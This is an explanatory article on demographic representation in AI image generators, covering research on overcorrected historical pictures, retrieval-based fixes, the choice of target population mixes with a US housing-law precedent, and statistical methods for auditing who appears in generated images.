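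To build the benchmark, researchers asked GPT-4o for famous events since 1700 on six continents and for the groups of people who took part. It then searched Wikipedia and labeled, for each group, the most common race or gender and every race or gender present. The benchmark has 756 items, 600 on race and 156 on gender. Two people checked 130 of them and found about 93% of the labels correct.

For each item, the researchers asked a model to show the faces of representative participants. They then repeated the request with one of two phrases from earlier research on reducing bias. One phrase asked for people "from diverse racial groups" (or gender groups). The other added "if all individuals can be" a participant "irrespective of" their skin color, race or gender. A classifier called FairFace sorted the faces in each picture into seven races and two genders.

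The main accuracy score is the share of seven groups that a picture correctly includes or leaves out. Suppose a picture of the Founding Fathers shows white, Black and East Asian faces. It correctly includes white people and leaves out four other groups, so it scores 5 out of 7, or 71%. A companion score subtracts the true number of groups from the number shown and divides by seven. This picture shows three groups instead of one, a surplus of 2 out of 7, or 29%.

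For race, DALL-E 3's accuracy fell from 64.9% without an added phrase to 56.6% with the first phrase and 56.4% with the second. The surplus grew from 19.0% to 28.4% and 31.0%. Stable Diffusion's accuracy fell less, from 63.7% to 58.6% and 60.8%.

DALL-E 3's pictures were already far from accurate when the request was unaltered. A surplus of 19.0% means about 1.3 racial groups too many per picture on balance. Combining the two scores separates wrongly added groups from missing ones. Without an added phrase, an average picture had about 1.9 wrongly added groups and 0.6 missing ones. With a phrase, it had about 2.5 or 2.6 wrongly added and 0.4 or 0.5 missing. The phrases therefore restored a few groups that the model had wrongly left out, but for each one restored, they added at least five that didn't belong.

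Some of the original surplus may have come from the classifier rather than the pictures, because a crowd gives it many faces to misread, and one misread face can add a race to the count. OpenAI's rewriting of prompts may also have contributed, because the researchers used DALL-E 3 with its default settings. But it can't be the whole explanation, since Stable Diffusion, which they ran themselves, also showed too many genders before they added any phrase to the prompt. Neither problem explains why accuracy dropped after they added a phrase, because both were present before and after.

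The loss of accuracy was also uneven. Averaged over the two phrases, DALL-E 3 showed more racial groups in 54.7% of cases, and accuracy fell in 63.8% of those. So in roughly a third of all cases, the phrase increased variety but made the image less historically accurate. In the rest, either the number of groups did not rise or accuracy did not fall. A general request for a range of people does not distinguish between these cases.

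The paper's most quoted figure, that the phrases increased the divergence from true diversity by 181.66% on average, needs some care because it averages DALL-E 3's relative increases. These were about 50% and 63% for race. The gender surplus roughly quadrupled, but from only 5.2%, and that small starting value pulls the average up.

### Looking up the facts first

Wan and colleagues' remedy keeps the diversity phrase but gives the system the historical facts before it draws. It takes four steps. Take a picture of the local population at the founding of the People's Republic of China in 1949:

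1. A language model writes search queries about the group. It asks which race was the most common and which races were present, and then asks about each race separately.
2. The system searches for these queries, keeps only Wikipedia pages, and picks out the most relevant passages.
3. A language model reads the passages and works out who took part.
4. It adds this to the image prompt, next to the diversity phrase, and DALL-E 3 draws the picture.

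A simpler version omits the search and has the language model describe the participants from its training data. The researchers also tried adding the instruction "Think step by step", which tells a language model to reason before it answers. They tested these additions only on DALL-E 3, because Stable Diffusion did not produce meaningful pictures from such long prompts. The table gives the results for race, with the surplus of groups in brackets.

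| What DALL-E 3 was given | With "from diverse racial groups" | With "irrespective of their skin color or races" |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity phrase only | 56.6% (28.4%) | 56.4% (31.0%) |
| Phrase and step-by-step reasoning | 64.8% (21.1%) | 62.9% (23.5%) |
| Phrase and recalled facts | 66.1% (22.0%) | 60.9% (26.3%) |
| Phrase and retrieved facts | 68.6% (15.0%) | 69.5% (14.4%) |
| No phrase at all | 64.9% (19.0%) | 64.9% (19.0%) |

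With retrieved facts and a diversity instruction, DALL-E 3 was more accurate than it had been with neither. For gender, retrieval raised accuracy under the "irrespective" phrase from 69.7% to 79.3%, slightly above the 78.4% without any phrase, and almost eliminated the surplus.

Reasoning alone recovered most of the accuracy lost on race but little of that lost on gender, where accuracy rose only to 71.8%. Wan and colleagues explain that the language model might correctly work out that only men took part in an event, then plan how to change that because the diversity phrase was still there. The system therefore also needs a rule about which instruction comes first. In the sorting procedure, the historical check comes before the request for a range of people, and that request applies only to what the check leaves open.

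The retrieval scores probably overstate the method's accuracy somewhat, because the researchers built the correct answers by searching Wikipedia and the method searches Wikipedia in the same way. If an article leaves out a group that was there, the answer key and the picture will probably both leave it out, and the picture will be marked correct. Even at the best result, 69.5%, a picture was wrong about two of the seven races on average. A lookup reduces overcorrection considerably, but these experiments do not show that it makes historical pictures reliable.

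### Historical errors without any instruction

Dropping the diversity instruction whenever a prompt mentions the past would prevent some false pictures, but the model would then fall back on its defaults, which produce historical errors of their own.

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić tested three open image models, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 Schnell. They generated 30,000 pictures from neutral prompts of the form "A person [activity] in the [time period]", using 100 activities and ten periods from the 17th century to the 21st. They labeled the people in the pictures with FairFace and compared the results with GPT-4o's estimates of who would plausibly have done each activity.

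FLUX.1 showed too many men in most settings, even for cooking and dining, which GPT-4o estimated was mostly women's work until the 20th century. But for education in the 17th and 18th centuries, it showed more women than estimated. The models generally overrepresented white people, though less so in the 21st-century pictures. Pictures of agriculture and religion had sharp increases in people who weren't white. The researchers suggest that the models relied on associations with the activity in their training data and gave too little weight to the period.

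Anachronistic objects in the pictures support that explanation. When the prompt mentioned listening to music, a model might give an 18th-century listener headphones. An automated check flagged anachronisms in 20% of Stable Diffusion 3's 19th-century pictures and 25% of its pictures set in the 1930s. The check agreed with human judges 75% of the time, so these rates are rough. Still, a model that makes such errors with objects is unlikely to be accurate about who lived in the period.

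The demographic results depend on GPT-4o's estimates, which the researchers present as a rough guide, not a substitute for historical records. Where published statistics existed, for education, farming and work since the 19th century, GPT-4o's figures for gender and continent were off by 4.64 percentage points on average. No comparable statistics existed for race. The prompts also name a century but no place, so it isn't clear which population a 17th-century farmer should come from, the same difficulty as with the medieval army. The large errors, such as showing men doing most of the historical cooking, are more convincing than any exact figure for race.

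### OpenAI's test for ahistorical people

In March 2025 OpenAI published a test of the opposite error, in which a model adds variety that doesn't belong. The prompts either name no demographic traits outright or describe a person so specifically that only one answer fits. OpenAI's two examples are "The founding fathers" and "A stereotypical Indian person". A picture counts as correct if the people have the expected traits, and the expected result is no variation. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison thought the test seemed inspired by Gemini's early mistakes.

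DALL-E 3 scored 92% and the newer 4o image generation scored 97%. These scores are much higher than the accuracy of around 65% that Wan and colleagues found for DALL-E 3, but OpenAI's test was easier because it used only cases with one right answer. Wan and colleagues included events in which several groups took part, and they counted a picture as correct only if it was right about every group. OpenAI also did not publish its full set of prompts or how many there were, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

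The same report contains better evidence that a system can tell the two kinds of request apart. For open prompts such as "a doctor", 90% of the individuals drawn by DALL-E 3 were classified as white, compared with 67% for the newer model. The newer model showed a wider range where the prompt left race open and made fewer errors where history determined it, which suggests that variety doesn't always come at the expense of accuracy. The comparison doesn't show what caused the improvement, because OpenAI had replaced the whole image generator, and the new one was built into a language model that presumably had more historical knowledge.

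The test leaves out requests that name a trait, so a system could score 100% and still fail to follow a request for a Black George Washington or a white veterinarian. The test would also miss errors in mixed settings such as the street in Tokyo, where no single answer is right. A fuller test would need prompts for each of the four checks, with a separate score for each.

Newer products have better tools for getting history right. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April, describes a "thinking mode" that can search the web and reason about a prompt before it draws. This resembles the retrieval remedy, with live search in place of Wikipedia. But neither this card nor OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September, includes a test for ahistorical people. Both concentrate on content that breaks OpenAI's rules, such as sexual or violent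 images. It is reasonable to guess that thinking mode prevents overcorrection, but OpenAI has not published numbers to support this.

In September 2025, a user of Adobe's image generator Firefly reported unwanted demographic mixtures in historical and sociological illustrations despite explicit instructions, according to Popular AI. A community expert on Adobe's forum described similar experiences and suggested specifying ethnicity in more detail. Popular AI notes that such posts are user reports, not controlled audits, so they can't show how common the problem is. But they suggest that at least one major product was still failing the simplest of the four checks more than a year after Gemini's pause.

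## Choosing the mix to aim for and turning it into prompts

An instruction to "show a range of people" doesn't specify how many of each group to show. Unless the developer chooses a *target mix* (the share of each group that the instruction should produce), the shares will depend on how the model reacts to the wording. A developer who chooses a target must then turn its percentages into whole numbers of pictures, which can change the mix considerably in a small set.

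### Five possible targets

Equal shares are the simplest target. They need no statistics, they favor no group, and anyone can check them by counting. They suit requests with no particular population behind them, such as "a smiling person". For occupations, they can be far from reality. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date*, women held 3.5% of US electricians' jobs in 2025 and 97.1% of preschool and kindergarten teaching jobs. Equal shares by race overstate small groups, and the size of the error depends on how many races are listed, since each gets a quarter of the pictures with four races and a seventh with seven. They can also understate a minority. Asian people hold 39.8% of US software developers' jobs but would appear in only 25% of the pictures under a four-way split.

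Matching the real workforce in a job avoids those errors and best answers the objection that an engineered mix misrepresents society. But today's workforce reflects decades of hiring, including years when many employers turned away women and Black applicants. Women hold 7.0% of US pilot and flight engineer jobs, and a careers leaflet for schoolgirls that showed pilots at that rate would undermine its purpose. For some requests, the available statistics also measure the wrong thing. Arrest records could supply a racial mix for "a person suspected of a crime", but they partly reflect how the police work.

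A hospital that wants patients to recognize themselves in its posters may prefer the mix of the local population. This target doesn't reproduce a profession's history of exclusion, and residents can compare it with what they see around them. But it does little for small groups. In a town that is 98% white, nearly every picture would show a white person. The pictures may also be used in places with a very different population. The developer also has to decide whether "local" means a city or a country, and find out where the user is.

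The argument for matching the world population is that a product sold everywhere shouldn't make one country's mix the default for everyone. About 59% of people live in Asia and 19% in Africa, so of every 20 people pictured, about 12 would be from Asia and 4 from Africa. That mix would be fair for a poster about humanity but would look strange in a leaflet about a clinic in Ohio.

Users can also set the mix themselves, since they know what the pictures are for. A nursing school that wants more male applicants could ask for half men, although men hold about 13% of US nursing jobs. But someone who wants a single picture is unlikely to bother setting a mix, and a landlord could use the same control to leave some people out of the pictures.

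Surveys don't settle which mix to aim for. In Sim and colleagues' survey, real workforce shares were more popular than equal numbers, but the question covered only women and men in jobs. It didn't cover race or include the local or world population as an option. OpenAI's long-term aim of fitting open requests to the user's location would lead toward a local mix.

### A target in housing law

US housing regulators chose the local population as the mix to aim for decades before image generators existed. The Department of Housing and Urban Development's rules in *Fair Housing Advertising* (1989) covered the human models in advertisements for homes. Under these rules, the models in a display campaign should be recognizable as "reasonably representing majority and minority groups in the metropolitan area", and should include both sexes and, when appropriate, families with children.

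The rules set no percentages. When HUD investigated a complaint, it counted following them as evidence that the advertiser had obeyed the law. They also required people to appear "in an equal social setting", so an advertisement showing a Black doorman and a white couple buying an apartment would not have met them, even though it included both Black and white people.

Two years later the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered almost exactly that pattern in *Ragin v. New York Times Company* (1991). Black home seekers and a fair housing group had sued the newspaper, saying that over 20 years its real estate advertisements had shown thousands of models, virtually none of them Black, and that the few Black people shown were usually maintenance workers, doormen, entertainers, athletes or children. The Fair Housing Act forbids publishing a housing advertisement that indicates a racial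 preference. The court held that the choice of models can indicate such a preference, and that the test is how an ordinary reader would understand the advertisement, whatever the advertiser intended.

The newspaper objected that this would lead to racial quotas. The court answered that the dispute over quotas is mainly about competition for jobs and college places, where people disagree about whether race should count at all. It called advertising a "make-up-your-own world" in which somebody chooses the setting, the weather, the clothes and the race of every person shown, so a conscious decision about race is almost inevitable. That reasoning applies at least as well to generated pictures, because no models are hired to make them.

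The court also thought the number of pictures mattered. An advertisement with one model or couple that ran two or three times would normally be lawful. One that ran several times a week for a year, with many white customers and Black staff, probably would not, because the advertiser had many chances to include everyone. However, the court would not add up advertisements from different advertisers. By that logic, a landlord who used an image model's default output in a year of advertisements could break the law, but thousands of landlords who each used it in a few advertisements would not together count as one violation.

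The ruling let the lawsuit continue but didn't find the newspaper liable. In a related case, *Ragin, Jr. v. The Harry Macklowe Real Estate Co*, a trial judge found that apartment advertisements broke the Act because they showed only white models. The Second Circuit affirmed that judgment in part and reversed it in part.

The Act's ban is still in force, but much of the guidance on it is gone. HUD removed the 1989 advertising rules from the federal code in 1996, although the regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Discriminatory advertisements, statements and notices* still refers readers to them. That regulation, which also appears in Corada's *Discriminatory Conduct Under the Fair Housing Act*, bans photographs and illustrations that convey that a home is or isn't available to people of a particular race, religion or sex, among other traits, but it doesn't require advertisers to represent any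 group.

A separate set of rules requires builders of federally insured housing to market it to all groups. HUD moved to rescind them in June 2025. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *HUD Seeks Comments on Its Rescission of Affirmative Fair Housing Marketing Regulations* (2025) lists HUD's reasons, which include the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection and the department's own "Color-Blind policy". The rules were still in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, in July 2026. The law firm Orrick (2026) reported that HUD has also withdrawn its guidance on housing advertisements on digital platforms, effective September 2025. The housing rules are a precedent for choosing a target, but federal policy is moving away from them.

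### Twenty pictures of a pilot

Suppose a user asks for 20 pictures of "an airline pilot" in the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics groups pilots with flight engineers and counted about 201,000 of them in 2025. Of these, 7.0% were women, 91.7% were white, 3.8% were Asian and 1.6% were Black. That leaves 2.9% for people of other races or more than one race. Multiplying each racial share by 20 gives 18.34 white pilots, 0.76 Asian, 0.32 Black and 0.58 other. The developer has to round these to whole numbers.

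| Pictures out of 20 | Equal shares | Pilots' workforce | US population | World population | Set by the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Men | 10 | 19 | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| White | 5 | 18 | 15 | – | 12 |
| Black | 5 | 0 | 3 | – | 2 |
| Asian | 5 | 1 | 1 | – | 3 |
| Other or several races | 5 | 1 | 1 | – | 3 |

For the US population, the split by sex is based on everyone aged 16 and over, of whom 51.2% are women. The racial split is based on all employed people, which only approximates the population. The world column has no racial split because no official source counts the world's people by American racial categories. The last column shows an imaginary user's choice, a mix halfway between equal shares and the makeup of the pilot workforce.

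Under the workforce target, rounding removes Black pilots. The same rounding rule would leave them out of any set of 31 or fewer pictures, so a service that fills many orders of 20 would never depict a Black pilot, even though its declared target includes them.

Rounding also distorts larger groups. In the US population column, the unrounded numbers are 15.14 white people, 2.54 Black, 1.50 Asian and 0.82 other. Rounding each to the nearest whole number gives 15, 3, 2 and 1, which adds up to 21 pictures instead of 20. A common fix is to round everything down and give the leftover pictures to the groups with the largest fractions. Here the two leftover pictures go to the "other" group (0.82) and the Black group (0.54). The Asian group (0.50) gets neither, so it makes up 7.5% of the workers but 5% of the pictures, while Black people make up 12.7% of the workers and 15% of the pictures.

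Combining traits makes the groups smaller still. If sex and race are unrelated among pilots, about 0.6% of pilots are women who aren't white, so a matching set would show one in every 172 pictures. Equal shares don't always divide evenly either. Two sexes and four races make eight combinations, so equal shares would require two and a half pictures of each in a set of 20, or three of each in a set of 24.

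The totals also depend on how the developer treats Hispanic people, whom the Bureau counts separately because they can be of any race. They hold 6.9% of pilots' jobs and 20.0% of all US jobs, so one of the 20 people would be Hispanic if the mix matches pilots, and four if it matches all US workers. Each of them would also have a race, such as white, Black or Asian. With equal shares, four people would be Hispanic if the developer treats "Hispanic" as a fifth race, and ten if the developer treats it as a yes-or-no trait like sex.

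### Quotas and random draws

A system can apply a target by fixing the count for each group in advance or by drawing a group at random for every picture. Over thousands of pictures the two methods give nearly the same mix, but in small sets they differ a lot. With even odds for women and men, a random set of four pictures shows only one sex 12.5% of the time and two of each just 37.5% of the time. Fixed counts give two of each every time. With four races at equal odds, only 9.4% of random four-picture sets include all of them.

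Larger sets still vary. With even odds, 26% of random sets of 20 contain 13 or more people of one sex. Under the workforce target for pilots, 23% of random sets contain no women, whereas sets built with the quota always include one.

Random draws work better for groups too small to be given a whole picture under the quota. They would include at least one Black pilot in 28% of the sets of 20, while the rounded quota would never include one. A developer can keep the advantages of both methods by carrying the fractions over from one set to the next. After two sets of 20 pilots, the target is 0.64 of a Black pilot, so the rounding rule above would place one in the second set.

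A service that makes one picture per request has no batch to divide by quota. The service can instead keep a running count across requests or choose whom to depict at random. Jang and colleagues found that language models are bad at random selection, so ordinary software should do it.

### A system that declares its target

*Who Defines Fairness?* describes a working version of the whole process, from choosing a target to checking the pictures. The researchers don't claim to know the right mix. They want the system to state which mix it is aiming for, so that people can dispute the choice and test the result. It works in five steps:

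1. The user picks a goal, such as equal shares, US figures, world figures or a custom mix.
2. A language model, GPT-4o in the experiments, identifies the subject of the prompt and returns a list of groups with their shares, its sources and a score for its confidence.
3. If the confidence is too low, the system falls back on equal shares of six skin types, or on another mix that the user has chosen.
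4. The system writes a separate prompt for each group, such as "a doctor who is Asian", and divides the pictures among these prompts, rounding much as in the pilot example.
5. It saves the target, the sources and the confidence score so that an auditor can compare them with the pictures.

The second step is the least reliable. In the paper's illustration for "doctor", the language model returned 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other, with a confidence of 0.82. The illustration doesn't name a country, but the categories are American. The Bureau's largest category of US physicians, which leaves out surgeons and some other specialists, is 65.5% white, 25.5% Asian and 5.6% Black, leaving 3.4% for everyone else. A set of 20 pictures would include four "other" doctors under the language model's figures and one under the Bureau's, and "other" doesn't specify what an image generator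 should draw. The researchers acknowledge that the figures can be wrong and that the errors carry over into the pictures. A developer who needs only a few dozen US occupations could copy the official table instead.

For the experiments, the researchers wrote 36 prompts for headshots. Thirty named an occupation, ten each of high, middle and low prestige. The other six asked for someone smiling or friendly, a crime suspect or someone with a criminal record, and someone short of money or without a stable home. These six used the fallback. The researchers kept arrest and poverty statistics out of the targets because such numbers partly reflect how the police work.

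They ran the full test on Realistic Vision, a version of Stable Diffusion tuned for photographs, and made 6,600 pictures. For each occupation, they made 50 pictures from the plain prompt and 50 for each of three targets. They then repeated the test of equal shares on three other models. Software estimated whether the skin tone of each face was light, medium or dark. The error score is the sum of the squared differences between each group's actual share and one third. It is 0 for an even split and 0.67 when every face falls in the same group.

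| Model | Error with the plain prompt | Error with equal shares as the target |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic Vision 5.1 | 0.129 | 0.030 |
| SDXL Turbo | 0.147 | 0.013 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.039 | 0.012 |
| DALL-E 2 | 0.029 | 0.007 |

In Realistic Vision's pictures of prestigious jobs, the share of people with the two darkest skin types rose from under 2% to 30%. In its pictures of low-prestige jobs, the darkest type had been overrepresented, and its share fell from 34% to 18%. The fallback also worked for the crime prompts, where the plain pictures had leaned toward darker skin. Each of the six skin types ended up within two percentage points of its 16.7% target.

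Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The improvements it lists for DALL-E 2 at each level of prestige don't follow from the errors printed beside them, although the average improvement does. The starting error for prestigious jobs in Realistic Vision, 0.179, is also too low for the skin tones reported, which imply at least 0.22. The direction of the change is clear on all four models, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

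In tests on Realistic Vision, separate prompts for each group also did better than three earlier methods for varying the people in pictures. Two of them, EntiGen and ITI-GEN, made skin tones less even than the plain prompt did, with average errors of 0.378 and 0.335. EntiGen made 93% of the people in low-prestige jobs dark-skinned. The researchers attribute this to captions often mentioning dark skin and rarely mentioning light skin, which makes words about skin tone push the model strongly in one direction. The third method, Fair Diffusion, had an average error of 0.086. It did better than the new system on middle-prestige jobs, but it worsened the skew toward dark skin in low-prestige jobs.

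The system uses race in its prompts but measures skin tone in the pictures. Prompts based on official statistics have to use racial labels because the statistics do. But race can't be reliably judged from a face, and an invented person has no ancestry to check, while software can estimate how light or dark the skin in a picture is. The researchers therefore don't claim that their pictures have the correct racial mix.

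This mismatch limits what the main results prove. For occupations, the target was equal shares of each race, but the error score measures how far a set of images is from equal shares of light, medium and dark skin. A set could match the racial target exactly and still score badly, because people of one race vary in skin tone. The target and the measurement were on the same scale only for the six prompts that used the fallback.

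The image model may also exaggerate the link between race and skin tone. In a stress test, the researchers set a target of 80% Black people for prestigious jobs, or 40 of 50 pictures. The software classified 43 of the 50 faces as the darkest skin type and none as the next two darkest. The word "Black" seems to have produced a single skin tone, so a set of pictures could meet its target mix of groups and still show almost no variation in skin tone within a group.

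The experiments never tested an occupation's real shares alone as a target. The third target, after equal shares and the stress test, was a half-and-half blend of equal shares and the language model's figures, like the user's mix in the pilot example. For prestigious jobs, this blend produced 48% light, 26% medium and 26% dark skin, which was between the plain prompt and equal shares, as intended. This suggests the system can follow an uneven target, but the experiments don't show how closely it would match a profession's real mix.

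The researchers tried a gender target only in a few sample pictures and left combinations of traits for later work. They also didn't check whether naming a person's race changed other parts of the picture, such as the clothes, setting or facial expression.

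## Measuring who appears in the output

To find out whether an instruction meets its target mix, a developer has to generate many outputs and count the people in them. Running the same prompts without the instruction gives the default output, and the difference between the two counts is the instruction's effect. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write the prompts before generating anything, and use only requests that leave the trait open. Requests that history settles need their own test.
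2. Run each prompt many times, with the same model version and settings and in a new conversation each time. Keep a count of refusals.
3. Label the people in each output by sex, race or whatever else the target covers.
4. Calculate the measures for each prompt separately before averaging them.
5. Compare the results with the target mix, and with the results for the same prompts without the instruction.

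In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach, but without a diversity instruction, to compare the output of three image models with US census figures. They wrote 150 prompts, each naming an occupation, a place or a surname, and ran each 100 times per model, producing 45,000 images. Every prompt ended with the same request for an ID-style portrait of one person looking at the camera. This makes faces easier to label, but the results may not hold for ordinary pictures, in which people are busy, turned away or part of a crowd.

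### Shares, entropy and distance from the target

A group's share is the number of people in it divided by the total number of people labeled. The gap between the most and least shown groups is the largest share minus the smallest, so 79% men and 21% women give a gap of 58 percentage points. With seven groups, the gap doesn't show the shares of the other five.

*Entropy* uses every group's share. For k groups with shares p₁ to pₖ, it is

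H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k

where a group that never appears adds nothing. Dividing by log k puts the result on a scale from 0, when everyone belongs to one group, to 1, when all groups have equal shares. Entropy drops slowly at first. A 60/40 split still scores 0.97, while a 90/10 split scores 0.47. It also doesn't show which group is ahead, since 79% women and 79% men score the same.

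The entropy score depends on the list of categories. A set of pictures divided evenly between white and Black people scores 1.0 if the list has only those two categories, but 0.36 if it has seven. Scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same categories.

Because entropy peaks at equal shares, it can't measure progress toward any other target. For that, a developer can use total variation distance, half the sum of the differences between the actual shares and the target shares t:

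D = ½ (|p₁ − t₁| + |p₂ − t₂| + … + |pₖ − tₖ|)

This is the fraction of pictures that would have to change group for the set to match the target. The table shows both measures for pictures of airline pilots. Women make up 7% of US airline pilots.

| Women among the pilots shown | Entropy | Distance from equal shares | Distance from the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 21% | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
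| 7% | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.07 |

A model that never shows a female pilot is closer to the workforce target than one that shows women as 21% of pilots. Anyone who reports the distance from a target should therefore also list the groups that never appeared.

The target figure may be uncertain. Gupta and Brown had to decide what "cleaner" means, because women are about 29% of US janitors and 89% of maids and housekeepers. They used a weighted average of 46%. Their models showed 8% to 20% women, below all three figures, but a model that showed 40% would have been above the figure for janitors and below the other two.

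### OpenAI's figures for two image generators

In the March 2025 report on its test for ahistorical people, OpenAI also measured the demographics of people depicted by DALL-E 3 and 4o image generation. The prompts asked for individuals, such as "a happy person" or "a doctor", and for groups, such as three construction workers. OpenAI ran each prompt 20 times. Besides shares and entropy, it reported the *frequency of heterogeneous outputs*, the percentage of prompts whose 20 runs showed more than one gender, race or skin tone.

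| | DALL-E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| **Individuals** | | |
| Women | 14% | 21% |
| Gender entropy | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Prompts showing both genders | 35% | 46% |
| White people | 90% | 67% |
| Race entropy | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Prompts showing more than one race | 52% | 85% |
| **Groups** | | |
| Women | 35% | 44% |
| Gender entropy | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Prompts showing both genders | 95% | 100% |
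| White people | 81% | 64% |
| Race entropy | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Prompts showing more than one race | 80% | 100% |

The newer model had a wider range on every measure. OpenAI cautioned that the data don't imply a single correct balance. But it also planned to raise the frequency of heterogeneous outputs and gender entropy, and raising entropy means moving toward equal shares.

### What pooled shares hide

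Two models could each show 79% men and 21% women when results are pooled across 100 prompts, but differ on individual prompts. One might show men 79% of the time for every prompt, while the other always shows a man for 79 of the prompts and always a woman for the remaining 21. A user who asks the second model for a doctor will get the same gender every time.

These models differ on measures calculated for each prompt. In the first model, each prompt has an entropy of about 0.74, or 0.70 on average when estimated from 20 pictures, because estimates from small samples tend to be slightly low. About 99% of its prompts would show both genders in 20 pictures, since the chance of 20 men in a row is 0.79 to the power of 20, or 0.9%. The second model would score zero on both measures.

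4o image generation had the same 79/21 split, but most prompts were far more one-sided than that total suggests. Only 46% produced both genders, and the entropy was 0.27, so it was closer to the second model. OpenAI apparently calculated entropy for each prompt and then averaged the results, because the pooled shares would give 0.74. If so, the 54% of prompts that showed only one gender had an entropy of zero, and the others averaged 0.59, roughly the score of a set with 17 people of one gender and 3 of the other.

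The frequency of heterogeneous outputs is a lenient measure, because a prompt counts even if its outputs show one woman and 19 men. It also rises with the number of runs per prompt. A prompt that produces women 5% of the time shows both genders in 64% of sets of 20 outputs but in 99% of sets of 100. Two developers can compare their frequencies only if they ran each prompt the same number of times.

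Pictures of groups need to be analyzed separately from pictures of one person. Twenty pictures of three construction workers contain 60 people, so a second gender has more chances to appear than in twenty pictures of one worker. Counting all 60 people together also hides how they are distributed across the pictures. A model that put women and men together in every picture could get the same score as one that alternated between all-female and all-male crews. To detect a system that puts one person of each race into every picture, an auditor also has to count the people of each race within each picture.

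### How many outputs to sample

Suppose that 4 of 20 pictures of a doctor show women. The observed share is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 42%. With 20 women in 100 pictures, the range narrows to about 13% to 29%. These are 95% confidence intervals from Wilson's formula, where p is the observed share, n the number of pictures and z = 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

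The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), wrongly gives a margin of zero when a group never appears. Wilson's formula shows that 20 pictures without a woman are still compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. Halving the margin takes about four times as many pictures.

Measuring an instruction's effect requires more pictures than measuring the default, because the counts with and without the instruction are both uncertain. If women appear in 4 of 20 pictures without the instruction and 10 of 20 with it, the increase is 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 28. With 100 pictures in each condition, the margin would be about 13 points.

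Gupta and Brown generated 100 pictures per occupation with each model, which gives a margin of error of up to 9.8 percentage points. Of their 80 results, 16 fell within that margin of an even split, and they treated those as only indicative. They were less careful with the effect of wording. The standard deviation in the share of men across five phrasings of each prompt rose from 9.6 points in the oldest version of Stable Diffusion to 13.3 in the newest, but each phrasing had only 20 pictures. If 79% of the pictures for an occupation showed men, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 9 points. Much of the oldest version's figure could therefore be noise, although the researchers used the same random starting points for every phrasing, which may have reduced the noise.

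An auditor with a fixed budget has to choose between more prompts and more images per prompt. According to a comparison by Mucher and colleagues, earlier audits ranged from 1,016 prompts with 6 images each to 8 prompts with 300 each. If one of six images shows a woman, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%, so six images are too few to support a claim about a single prompt such as "a doctor". An audit with six images per prompt can still give a good average over many occupations. A small set of prompts with 300 images each gives reliable figures for those prompts but little information about others.

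### Labeling people who don't exist

Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues argue in *Stable Bias* (2023) that the people in generated pictures have no inherent gender or ethnicity. A label records only how a viewer, or a program trained on viewers' labels, would read the picture, so the result depends on who or what does the labeling. Labels are still useful because most of the concern about defaults is about how viewers read the pictures.

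Luccioni and colleagues found that two programs described the same pictures differently. A captioning program used a gendered word such as "man" or "woman" in 97.7% of its captions, while a program that answered a question about the person's appearance used one in 45.6% of its answers. None of the captions used "non-binary".

The list of races also limits what an auditor can find. Mucher and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash sort each face into exactly one of five categories: White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or Other. A person who looks both Black and Hispanic could not be recorded as both.

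*Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested how accurate such programs are on generated faces, using pictures whose prompts gave everyone the same race and gender, such as "a group of three Black women". Two classifiers, FairFace and CLIP, matched the requested race 95% to 96% of the time and the requested gender more than 99% of the time. DeepFace, which Gupta and Brown used, matched race 88% of the time and gender 93% of the time. The researchers left out Middle Eastern and Latino people because earlier work had found that classifiers often confuse them with other groups. The test is also probably easier than a real audit, since a model told to draw a Black woman may draw one whose race and gender are easy to recognize.

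Small error rates matter a lot for some measures. Suppose a classifier gets gender wrong 7% of the time and a prompt produces only men. The measured share of women would be about 7%, which is a tolerable error. But if the mistakes are independent, there is a 77% chance that at least one of 20 men gets the label "woman", which would make the prompt count as showing both genders. Even with an error rate of 1%, that chance would be 18%.

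OpenAI gave no error rate for the labels in its bias tests. The gender labels must have been fairly accurate, because 54% of 4o's prompts for individuals produced a single gender in all 20 runs, which would be unlikely if the error rate were much above 3%. The race results are harder to judge, because classifiers make more mistakes with race and the seven categories included Latino and Middle Eastern people. Some of the 85% of prompts that appeared to produce more than one race may have done so only because a face was mislabeled.

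Luccioni and colleagues avoided assigning labels. They generated 2,040 pictures from 68 prompts that combined words for gender and ethnicity, and used software to group the pictures into 24 clusters by appearance. They then checked which clusters pictures of 146 professions resembled. About 40% fell into a single cluster, made up largely of pictures from prompts for white men or for people of unstated gender. This method doesn't force anyone into a category, but the clusters don't correspond to population groups, so a developer can't easily compare the result with a target of, say, 13% Black people.

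### Skin tone

The usual way to measure skin tone starts by describing color in CIELAB, a system in which L* is lightness and b* runs from blue to yellow. *Who Defines Fairness?* crops each picture to the face and calculates the individual typology angle,

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*)

with a higher angle for lighter skin. It then sorts the angles into the six types of the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists designed to classify patients' skin. A number like this looks more objective than a racial label, but it depends on the lighting. A brighter exposure raises L* and can move the same face into a lighter type.

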